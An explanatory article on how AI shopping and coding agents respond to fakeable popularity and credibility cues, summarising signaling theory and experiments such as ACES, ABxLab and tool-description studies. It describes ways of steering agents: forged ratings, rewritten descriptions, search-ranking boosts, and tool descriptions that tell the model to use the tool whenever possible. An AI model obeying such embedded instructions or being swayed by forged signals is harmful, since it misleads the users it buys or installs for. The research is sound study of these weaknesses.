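# How language models weigh popularity and credibility signals that can be faked

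## What are popularity and credibility signals, and when are they evidence?

Popularity signals and credibility cues help people, and now language models, judge things they have not examined themselves. A popularity signal is a number or label showing how many others chose or liked something, such as stars, downloads, ratings or followers. A credibility cue is a feature of a text or its source that suggests it deserves trust, such as a known name, an endorsement, citations or a confident tone. Both matter to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by browsing, buying or installing software. Suppose an agent needs a package (a bundle of reusable code) for reading spreadsheets and finds two unfamiliar ones with similar descriptions, one with 4,000 downloads and the other with 40. Choosing the first is sensible if good packages tend to get more downloads than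 bad ones, which depends partly on who can produce downloads and how easily.

### How the signals reach a model

A language model works from the text that its surrounding program gives it. When an agent searches a registry, a public catalogue from which users install packages or tools, it gets back lines of text, one of which might include "4,000 downloads". Any record of which accounts and machines made those downloads stays with the registry.

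Product ratings can arrive in a similar way. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* defines the format in which sellers send their catalogues to the company, with one row per item. The star rating and review count are optional fields in the same row as the title and description. OpenAI requires both figures to describe the same set of reviews, but the feed doesn't include the reviews themselves. OpenAI therefore can't verify the figures from the row alone, though it may check them by other means.

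The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. A server sends the model a list of tools, and the model can choose and call one without a person selecting it. Each tool has a name and usually a free-text description, both written by whoever runs the server. The protocol requires client programs to treat a tool's "annotations", which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol also doesn't guarantee that server names are unique, so two unrelated servers can use the same one.

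A skill is a downloadable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, an agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, and reads the full instructions after it decides to use the skill. The skill's author writes the description, which can run to 1,024 characters and can praise the skill. The author can also enter an author's name in an optional metadata field.

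Registries add numbers that the author does not write. ClawHub is the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation of May 2026, the registry tracked stars and downloads to improve ranking and visibility, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish. A star could therefore raise a skill in the search results and, if the model saw the count, also give the model a reason to pick it. The November 2026 edition requires only an account "old enough to pass the upload gate". It also describes install counts as totals of events that the software may send when a logged-in user installs something, and that any user can switch off.

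These signals come in six broad kinds, and they differ in who can make them.

| Kind | Example | What it stands for | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4,000 downloads, 900 stars | Wide use or interest | Users, automated systems, fake accounts |
| Rating | 4.6 out of 5 | Satisfied buyers | Reviewers, honest or paid |
| Endorsement | "Recommended by dentists" | Approval by someone informed | The endorser, or a seller who invents one |
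| Review text | A paragraph on how a pair of shoes wore | Experience of use | Anyone who can post |
| Source name | A newspaper, a large software maker | A record of reliability | The source, or someone borrowing its name |
| Prose style | Citations, exact figures, an assured tone | Knowledge and care | Any competent writer, or a language model |

These kinds of signal also overlap. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer documentation, more code examples and more links to code and papers. Careful developers may both build better models and document them better, or good documentation may attract users regardless of the model's quality. This kind of comparison cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, a high popularity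 count partly reflects how well something was presented.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard economic account of when a signal can keep its meaning among people who would like to abuse it. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are, so it pays them according to their education. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers a half, counting time and effort as well as fees. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everybody else.

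A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is worse than the 1 available without it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is better than 1 if *y\** is below 2. So if the employer sets the required level of education, *y\**, between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will get it. The employer's belief that educated workers are better then turns out to be correct, even if the education taught them nothing.

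If less productive workers can buy a convincing fake diploma for 0.1, they net 1.9 instead of 1, so all of them buy one and the diploma no longer distinguishes them from more productive workers. Spence's general condition is that a signal must cost less for those with more of the quality it stands for. A package's stars can meet this condition, because a good package collects them as a by-product of being useful, while a bad one has to get them some other way. That other way has a forging cost, which is the money, time and risk it takes to produce the signal without the quality. The signal stays reliable as long as forging it costs more than the forger stands to gain.

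Economists call a message cheap talk when it involves no expense or effort for anyone. Such messages can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company called Rayco, which has to place her in a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding job when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability in either case, and the claim carries no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that a speaker with a limited reason to exaggerate can still convey coarse information, and that talk becomes more informative as the two parties' interests come closer.

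A package description usually mixes claims that its author has little reason to fake with claims that help the author whether or not they are true. Someone who publishes a spreadsheet reader gains little by describing it as a calendar, so the description of what the package does is mostly believable. But the same person benefits from writing "fast, secure and trusted by thousands" even if it is false. A model that gives the whole description one level of trust will trust the first kind of claim too little or the second too much. Theory may overstate the problem a little, since Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, but a registry open to everyone is also open to the people who lie most readily.

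Goodhart's law describes what happens to a signal once many people start choosing by it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal from the start. In the extremal case, the link between them fails at extreme values. In the causal case, pushing up the measure may do nothing for the goal because the measure never caused it. In the adversarial case, other parties manipulate the measure for their own ends, for example by forging stars. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure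 further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

### Putting a number on it

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a signal deserves. In its odds form, the odds that an item is good after seeing the signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

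odds after = odds before × (share of good items with the signal ÷ share of bad items with the signal)

Suppose that 30% of good packages have many stars and 1% of bad ones do. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 1 = 30. Suppose also that the registry holds one good package for every four bad ones, so a package picked at random has odds of 1 to 4 of being good, or a 20% chance. If it has many stars, the odds rise to 30 to 4, or an 88% chance. Stars are strong evidence in this case, and it would be a mistake for an agent to ignore them.

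Suppose the makers of some bad packages then start buying stars. If one in ten of the bad packages that lacked many stars gains them this way, the share of bad packages with many stars rises from 1% to 10.9% (1% plus 10% of the other 99%). The likelihood ratio falls to 30 ÷ 10.9, or about 2.8, and a package with many stars is now more likely to be bad than good.

| Share of remaining bad packages that buy stars | Bad packages with many stars | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a starred package is good |
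|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.9% | 2.8 | 41% |
| 3 in 10 | 30.7% | 0.98 | 20% |
| 5 in 10 | 50.5% | 0.59 | 13% |

The good packages are the same in every row. A strong signal is strong because it is rare among bad items, and forgery makes it more common among them. The ratio halves when just 1% of bad packages cheat. When about three in ten cheat, the stars carry no information, and beyond that they are evidence against the package.

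A lack of stars is much weaker evidence than their presence. In the version of the example without faked stars, 70% of good packages and 99% of bad ones have none, so this multiplies the odds that a package is good by 0.71. An agent that rejects every package with 40 downloads is therefore mostly relying on weak evidence.

If stars and downloads were independent among good packages, and also among bad ones, an agent could combine the two signals by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A seller who buys both breaks that assumption, so the second signal adds little evidence to the first.

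### How well honest signals do

The 30% and 1% are invented. Measured figures for real signals are more modest, even before anyone cheats.

The best test for software comes from *The Fault in Our Stars*, a paper by Koch, Klein and Johns presented in March 2024. They tested whether GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks on the main code-sharing site, and registry downloads reflect real use. They wrote rules to detect 58 JavaScript libraries that run in a visitor's browser, then looked for those libraries on the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites. Their crawler could read about 71% of these pages. Detected deployments had a distance correlation of 0.61 with stars and 0.63 with downloads. Distance correlation runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up relationships that do not follow a straight line.

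That is a moderately strong link between popularity and use, but it comes from a small set of libraries, and the selection favoured large, recognisable ones. Wide use is also not proof that a library is good, and it is even weaker evidence that the library is safe. Across 925,978 projects in three programming languages, stars and downloads agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and only 0.14 for JavaScript. Some of this mismatch can arise without any faking, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and a registry cannot distinguish an update or a test from a new user. One library in the set of 58 had 7.8 million downloads, no stars and no detected deployment.

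Koch and colleagues also found that a package's star count may belong to a different project. Stars attach to a code repository, and the package's author states which repository that is. One Ruby package with 1,953 downloads pointed to the repository of React, a JavaScript library with more than 216,000 stars and no Ruby code. An agent that looked up the stars through that link would have credited the package with one of the highest totals on GitHub. Among JavaScript packages in their data with at least 1,000 downloads, the median was 4,318 downloads, so the package with 4,000 in the opening example is ordinary.

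Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, compared popularity with performance on Hugging Face, where 0.0015% of models receive 95% of downloads. They tested more than 2,000 models from four families, each made up of an original release and the variants that others derived from it. The best of the popular official versions ranked only between 30th and 62nd in its family on average, but it was 11 to 18 percentage points more accurate than a random pick. The best available model was only 1 to 3 points more accurate than the popular choice in three of the families, but 14 points more accurate in the fourth, Mistral-7B. In this test, download counts helped users avoid broken and mediocre models but were a poor guide to the best one.

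Star ratings of consumer goods are weaker evidence of quality. *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average Amazon ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with test scores from the magazine Consumer Reports, and found that the two matched poorly. Ratings did not predict resale prices either, and they were higher for expensive products and premium brands at the same tested quality. In CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), de Langhe said that the higher-rated of two products was objectively better 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is a likelihood ratio of 57 ÷ 43, or about 1.3.

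Ratings may capture qualities buyers care about that laboratory tests miss, such as comfort or looks, so 1.3 probably understates how useful ratings are to a shopper. People still give ratings far more weight than that. Shoppers in the same research relied heavily on the average and didn't discount it when it came from only a few ratings. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated the finding that consumers rely on ratings more than they should.

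An agent that knows nothing else about the two spreadsheet packages can therefore reasonably take the one with 4,000 downloads. But it should give that number less weight in a registry where a script can produce it overnight than in one where it took 4,000 separate people. Detected use on thousands of independent websites would deserve more trust than stars or downloads, because a forger would have to get into all those websites to fake it. The right weight also depends on what a forger gains, and it changes over time because that gain grows with every agent that installs whichever package has the larger number.

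## How strongly do ratings, review counts and badges move AI shopping agents?

Researchers have measured the effect of these signals most precisely in shopping, because they can build a mock shop and change one number at a time. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES and first used it to test leading models of August 2025. The agent gets a shopping request, sees a page of eight products of one kind, such as toothpastes or office lamps, and picks one to buy. It doesn't scroll or read reviews, so it can base its choice only on titles, prices, average ratings, review counts and badges.

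Before each trial, the software shuffles the positions, changes the prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts, and randomly assigns three badges. "Sponsored" marks a paid placement, "Overall Pick" is the shop's recommendation, and a scarcity tag indicates low stock. In a real shop, a highly rated lamp may also be a better lamp from a better-known maker. In these trials, the software randomly chooses which lamp gets an extra tenth of a star, so if the agent picks that lamp more often, the rating is the reason.

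### The choice model

The team then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices among several options. It gives each product on the page a score:

score = position effect + badge effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × ln(number of reviews) + *c* × rating + product constant

The fitting procedure finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and the other effects that best reproduce each model's choices (between 3,756 and 3,953 per model). Because the score uses logarithms (ln), going from 50 reviews to 100 changes it as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The product constant captures the effect of everything the experiment didn't change, such as the brand. The probability that the agent picks a product is *e* raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products.

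So adding *x* to a product's score multiplies its odds by *e*ˣ. For GPT-4.1, *c* is 8.3, so a rating 0.1 higher adds 0.83 to the score and multiplies the odds by 2.29. A product that GPT-4.1 picks 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The extra tenth of a star raises the odds to 2.29 to 9, a 20.3% chance. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
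|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Scarcity tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Each signal moved all three models in the same direction, except the scarcity tag, which had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. The effects differed a good deal in size. The shop's recommendation more than quadrupled the product's chance of being chosen with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only doubled it with GPT-4.1, which responded most strongly to ratings and review counts. For all three models, raising the rating by a tenth of a star had about as much effect as tripling the number of reviews.

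On a poster about the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues show real listings for two toothpastes from the same list. The Colgate costs $12.96, is rated 4.7 with 47,933 reviews and has the "Overall Pick" badge. The Boka costs $35.97, is rated 4.5 with 44,311 reviews and has the "Sponsored" badge. With Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients, the lower price multiplies Colgate's odds against Boka by 5.2, the "Overall Pick" badge by 2.9, the higher rating by 2.7 and the absence of a "Sponsored" badge by 1.1. The extra 3,622 reviews multiply them by only 1.03. Together these favour Colgate by about 48 to 1, before counting position and any preference the model has for either brand.

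Allouah and colleagues divided each signal's effect by the price coefficient to estimate how much a seller who gained that signal could raise the price without losing share. For a rating 0.1 higher, the increase was about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% with GPT-4.1. For twice as many reviews, it was 17%, 19% and 37% in the same order. For the "Overall Pick" badge, it was 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 65% with GPT-4.1. The models were still about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are in published estimates, with demand falling 1.6% to 2.2% for each 1% rise in price.

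Agents slightly penalize the "Sponsored" badge, which is sensible because any seller can buy it. Advertising to agents may still be worthwhile, because an advertisement usually also gets the product a better position. The experiment didn't measure the effect of position, since it compared products in the same position with and without the badge.

### What sellers can do with the text

Sellers in most shops can't set their own ratings, but they write their own descriptions. For each kind of product, Allouah and colleagues picked one of the eight products at random and gave a second model the screenshot, the product's features and each competitor's share of sales. They asked this model to rewrite the product's description to appeal more to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then reran the same 200 trials with the new description.

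The average gain from the new description was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the combinations of product and model, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the difference was sometimes large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone case with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller could probably gain more than the averages by testing a few versions against a model before publishing and keeping the ones that work.

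### The next generation of models

Besbes and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2025 with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. They report that the agents still preferred products that were cheaper, better rated, more reviewed or recommended by the shop, and were still less likely to choose sponsored ones.

The models' choice of product was much less stable, even though nothing about the products had changed. Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing guide that covers the later results, gives the example of a Fitbit watch, whose share rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. Among phone cases, GPT-4.1 picked one brand 63% of the time and GPT-5.1 picked a different one 95% of the time.

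The newer models almost never failed a simple test in which one product was plainly cheaper or better rated than otherwise equal ones. So they had become better at recognizing the signals, but they still differed in how they weighed one signal against another. Rewriting product descriptions also still worked, with a significant gain in about a third of cases and a positive average effect for five of the six models in the two rounds.

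### Two products and one added line

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave many more models a simpler choice. Their software, ABxLab, rewrites each page of a shopping site before the agent reads it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must add one of the products to the cart. The products are in the same category, with prices no more than 50% apart and ratings within 10 points out of 100 (half a star out of five).

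In some trials, the software added one of ten lines under one product's title. A typical line was "This product is a best seller!" Others claimed 50,000 purchases or an expert recommendation, offered free shipping or a second item free, or warned that the product could not be returned. Combining 50 product pairs, ten lines and three conditions (no line, a line on the first product, a line on the second) gave 1,500 set-ups. Seventeen models completed these set-ups, for a total of more than 80,000 trials including follow-up experiments. Thirty people recruited online also made 50 choices each.

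The results for a few of the models are below. Each figure shows how much an advantage changes the chance that the agent picks a product, in percentage points. In a choice between two products, an effect of 80 points means the agent picks the one with the advantage about nine times in ten.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added line | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
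|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 | 56 | 9 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 9 | not tested | 10 | not tested |

In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, nearly always chose the first product it saw, regardless of what the page showed.

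The columns with equal ratings come from follow-up experiments. Cherep and colleagues picked new pairs of products with identical ratings, then used their software to make the prices identical as well. With ratings equal, most models became far more sensitive to price. With both equal, the added line often determined the choice. Its effect on GPT-5 was 13 points when ratings and prices differed, 22 when only ratings were equal, and 53 when both were. Many of the models seem to choose by rating first, then by price, and then by whatever else is on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, since the added line moved it by 37 points even when ratings and prices differed.

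In a separate set of product pairs, a larger gap in rating or price usually did not make the models much more likely to pick the better rated or cheaper product. Cherep and colleagues conclude that a modest lead produces most of the effect. If they are right, a seller forging a rating only needs to make it slightly higher than competitors' ratings.

The strongest of the ten lines named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, the product review site owned by The New York Times. The offer of a second item for free, which is a real saving, came second, and "Best seller" came third. A real Wirecutter recommendation would be good evidence, since the site tests products and the seller doesn't choose the winner. The models gave the line the weight that a real recommendation would deserve, but in the experiment it was just a sentence on a product page, which a seller could add whether or not Wirecutter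 had recommended the product.

The average effect of the added lines is hard to interpret because it mixes such claims with things a careful buyer should care about. Free shipping and the right to return a product are worth money, so a model that responds to those lines isn't being fooled.

### How different are people?

Cherep and colleagues stress the comparison with people, whose choices moved by only 5 points for ratings and 9.9 for the added lines, far less than o4 Mini's 81 points. But the human figures come from 30 participants, and of the four effects measured, only that of the added lines was statistically significant. Most of that effect came from the Wirecutter line, which also moved the models most.

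A 5-point effect also fits badly with research by de Langhe and colleagues, who found that shoppers rely heavily on average ratings. But Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture shop Wayfair, where an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. People who click through 50 pairs of products they aren't going to buy may not look very hard at the ratings. They may also choose by taste, which differs from person to person and makes any single signal look weak on average. Most of these models probably do respond more strongly and uniformly than people, but the numbers aren't good enough evidence that they respond "sixteen times as strongly".

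The forced choice inflates the effects measured in the models. An agent that must choose between two nearly equal products can use any difference on the page to break the tie. In an ordinary shop, it could look at a third product, read the reviews, search for the Wirecutter article or ask the user what matters. Even a sentence about the user's preferences sharply changed how the agents weighed their options in both ABxLab and ACES. The figures for products with equal ratings and prices are therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of a line of text.

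### Position on the page

Agents also respond to where a product appears. Shops often sort by popularity, so fake sales figures or star ratings can also move a product to a better position. If an experiment doesn't shuffle the order, a preference for the first item can look like a preference for the most popular one.

In ACES, a product's position on the page had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it sat in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it moved to the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of the price, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset only a 17% increase. The effect persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. Position preferences also changed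 unpredictably between model versions. Agile Brand Guide notes that the position GPT-4.1 favoured most was the one GPT-5.1 favoured least.

ABxLab also found that the effect of product order varied between models. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 89 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku disfavoured it by 35. Most of the larger models showed little order effect when ratings and prices differed, but favoured the second product when these were equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 2 points to 11 when ratings were equal, and to 47 when prices were equal too.

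Other experiments found much weaker position bias. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested lists of five hotels, and on average the models recommended the fifth only 3.7 points less often than the first. Order had little effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared models with people on randomly ordered lists and found that people had a stronger position bias than the models.

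These results are easier to reconcile if position mostly works as a tie-breaker. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) supports this reading. Its agents chose the first of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, but in about 65% of the trials where the only other difference was a weak cue. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affects the final choice mainly when the model runs at a lower reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. An agent built to save money and time is therefore probably more affected by position than the same model given longer to reason.

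### Tests from late 2026

Most of the models above are now a year or more old, and newer tests give mixed results. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, published on 25 November, Manic (2026) tested nine models on Christmas shopping in a total of 6,156 runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model had an equal share of the runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

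An obviously fake deal is an easier test than a forged rating because the offer contains signs that it is fake, whereas a bought 4.8 looks exactly like an earned one. The eight models that failed are therefore unlikely to do well against careful forgery. Claude Opus's clean record is good evidence that a model can avoid falling for obvious fakes, but it doesn't show that the same model would resist a bought rating, because nothing on the page would reveal that the rating was bought.

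Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight common promotional devices on four models. Only product ratings consistently moved the agents in the way they move people. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. ACES similarly found that a scarcity tag had either no effect or a slightly negative one. These results suggest that the models aren't easily swayed by marketing in general, and that they discount pressure tactics but respond to ratings, the signal that most resembles evidence.

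*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wadi and Ma gave eight models a simulated shop and an artificial cost for inspecting a product's details. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and inspection had a cost. The experiment concerned prices, but an inspection cost should also make agents rely more on stars and badges, which they can read without opening anything.

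AI shopping agents also still vary in general competence. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payments company Visa, with Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scoring highest. This is only weak evidence about popularity signals, since an agent can fail to buy a television for many reasons.

### Is a strong response a mistake?

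Cherep and colleagues' description of the models as "strongly biased choosers" is too harsh for much of what they measured, because even weak evidence justifies a completely consistent choice when there is nothing to weigh against it. Suppose an agent must choose between two products and knows only that one has a higher rating. If the higher-rated product is better 57% of the time, the figure de Langhe gave for Amazon, the agent does best by always choosing it, and will be right 57% of the time. An agent that chose it in only 57% of cases, in proportion to the evidence, would be right just 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²). Similarly, most users would want an agent to always take the cheaper of two equally rated products.

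So a large effect in percentage points shows that a model chooses consistently, not that it overrates the signal. A better test is how much more it will pay for a higher rating, and by this measure GPT-4.1 does seem to overrate ratings. It accepts a 67% premium for a tenth of a star, so it is as likely to choose a $50 lamp rated 4.5 as a similar $30 lamp rated 4.4. Some of this may come from the set-up, in which the agent spends someone else's money and has no stated budget. Even so, it's hard to imagine a user who would want to pay the extra $20.

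*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the value of added text more cleanly. It offers a model two identical pairs of headphones, adds a line of text to one, and raises that pair's price until the model is equally likely to choose either. With no added text, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the more expensive pair in only 1% of trials when it cost 10% more. But it would pay 21.4% more for a pair with the strongest claim of popularity and 19.8% more for one with an expert's endorsement. Mild claims of popularity were worth about 1%, less than the 2% for a neutral line. These premiums are much smaller than those in ACES, probably because the ACES products really differ, so a price rise changes fewer choices.

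Forged ratings can make ratings useless even for a simple choice between two products. On the 57% figure, the better product has the higher rating in 57 of every 100 pairs. If the seller of the worse product buys enough fake ratings to take the lead in 7 of those 57, the higher-rated product is better only half the time. The agent can't detect this from the page, because the fake ratings look like real ones.

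A small number of fake reviews may be enough to put a product in the lead. A product with 100 reviews and an average of 4.3 needs 17 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.4, while one with 5,000 reviews needs 834. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, that tenth of a star would raise a product's share of sales from 10% to about 20%. Sellers with the fewest honest reviews can therefore buy this advantage most cheaply, and agents also have the least information about their products.

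## Do stars, downloads and claims of wide use decide which software agents pick?

Every listing in the mock shops showed a rating, but an agent choosing software may see no popularity count at all. Usually, a search first cuts thousands of items to a short list, and the model then picks from it. A popularity count can affect either step.

### Where a count enters the choice

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled ClawHub's search ranking as a sum of three terms:

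score = word match + similarity in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

A skill's score rises with the logarithm of its downloads, so the first 579, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, add more to the score than the next 300,000 do. Each fake download therefore raises the score most when a skill has few downloads.

Saha and colleagues also added a short text to some skills to make them match common searches better. With this text and no downloads, a skill outranked newly published real skills in 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the real skills had collected some downloads by then.

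The second step depends on what the listing contains. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports that a model using the Model Context Protocol sees only the server's name and each tool's name, description and input fields. A figure such as "10,000 users" therefore reaches the model only if the tool's author types it into the description.

Some agents get real counts. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the text of find-skills, a skill for searching the Skills.sh registry. It instructs the agent to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and to show the user the install count. An agent that follows this rule would start to prefer a skill with 900 installs if it gained another 100, but the same increase wouldn't help a skill that already had 5,000.

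A coding agent can also use a library from its training data without searching for one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of varied tasks. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), the median recommended library had roughly 5,500 to 8,500 GitHub stars, depending on the model, and was more than seven years old. These models favoured popular libraries without being shown any popularity counts, probably because popular libraries take up more of the training text. Buying stars would do little to change this preference in a model that is already trained. Buying stars matters more for skills and tools, because most are too new or obscure for a model to have learned about them in training.

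### What a description can do

The best-known experiment on tool choice is in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 258 user requests from a public benchmark, each needing one tool, and added a copy of that tool that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran each request twice, with the tools' order swapped, because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of trials and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second.

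The strongest edit combined assertive wording, a longer description, a usage example and claims that the tool was actively maintained and trusted by OpenAI and over 100,000 users. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of trials and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was about 11 to 1.

Only one part of that edit is a popularity signal. A second round of 1,316 trials per comparison tested the parts separately on ten models, including o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Each cell below shows the percentage of trials in which the model correctly used the edited tool, followed by the percentage for the original. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because a model may call both tools.

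| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | 87.5 / 10.6 | 83.5 / 4.4 | 87.2 / 0.0 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 87.7 / 20.6 | 68.5 / 19.2 | 83.8 / 1.7 |
| Usage example | 50.4 / 40.6 | 57.3 / 29.5 | 50.5 / 33.7 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 61.6 / 48.0 | 45.4 / 42.6 | 76.0 / 8.8 |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 64.7 / 51.4 | 45.0 / 43.0 | 58.8 / 27.3 |
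| All combined | 78.1 / 9.7 | 78.6 / 5.4 | 45.4 / 37.8 |

Adding a claim of wide use to a tool's description was one of the less effective changes. GPT-4.1 used the tool with the claim about 1.3 times as often as the original, and o4-mini used it 2.2 times as often, but the claim made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B. Assertive wording increased use far more, though part of that wording was an instruction to use the tool whenever possible. In the first round, that instruction alone tripled GPT-4.1's relative use of the tool. Some of the effect therefore comes from models following instructions in a description, which is a different weakness from believing a false claim.

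The size of the claimed number made no visible difference. With GPT-4.1, a claim of 1,000 GitHub stars gave a ratio of 1.18 to 1, and a claim of 100,000 stars gave 1.16 to 1. Claims of ten thousand users and ten million users also had about the same effect. If these numbers worked as evidence, claiming a hundred times as many stars should have had a larger effect. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the claim of popularity regardless of the number in it.

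### Popularity compared with other praise

Newer models show a similar order of effects. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each trial offered two equivalent tools, one with added praise that contained no numbers or claims about what the tool could do. Calling a tool popular among developers raised its share of choices by 18 percentage points with nano and 16 with mini. Superlatives such as "world-class" raised it by 31 and 39 points, and four kinds of praise together raised it by 44 and 43.

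Wang kept three kinds of application, such as restaurant lookup, out of the main analysis and used them once as a final check. The combined praise still worked in this check, with gains of 35 and 31 points, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect. The lack of a significant result is weak evidence against an effect of claimed popularity, because the check could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points, and claimed popularity had an effect of 16 to 18 points in the main data.

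Stating a checkable technical specification, such as a weather forecast's resolution, raised nano's choices by 28 points, slightly less than an empty superlative did. In earlier, exploratory trials on five models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise lowered the tool's share by 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to any single kind of praise in those trials, but it chose the listing with the full sales text 68% of the time.

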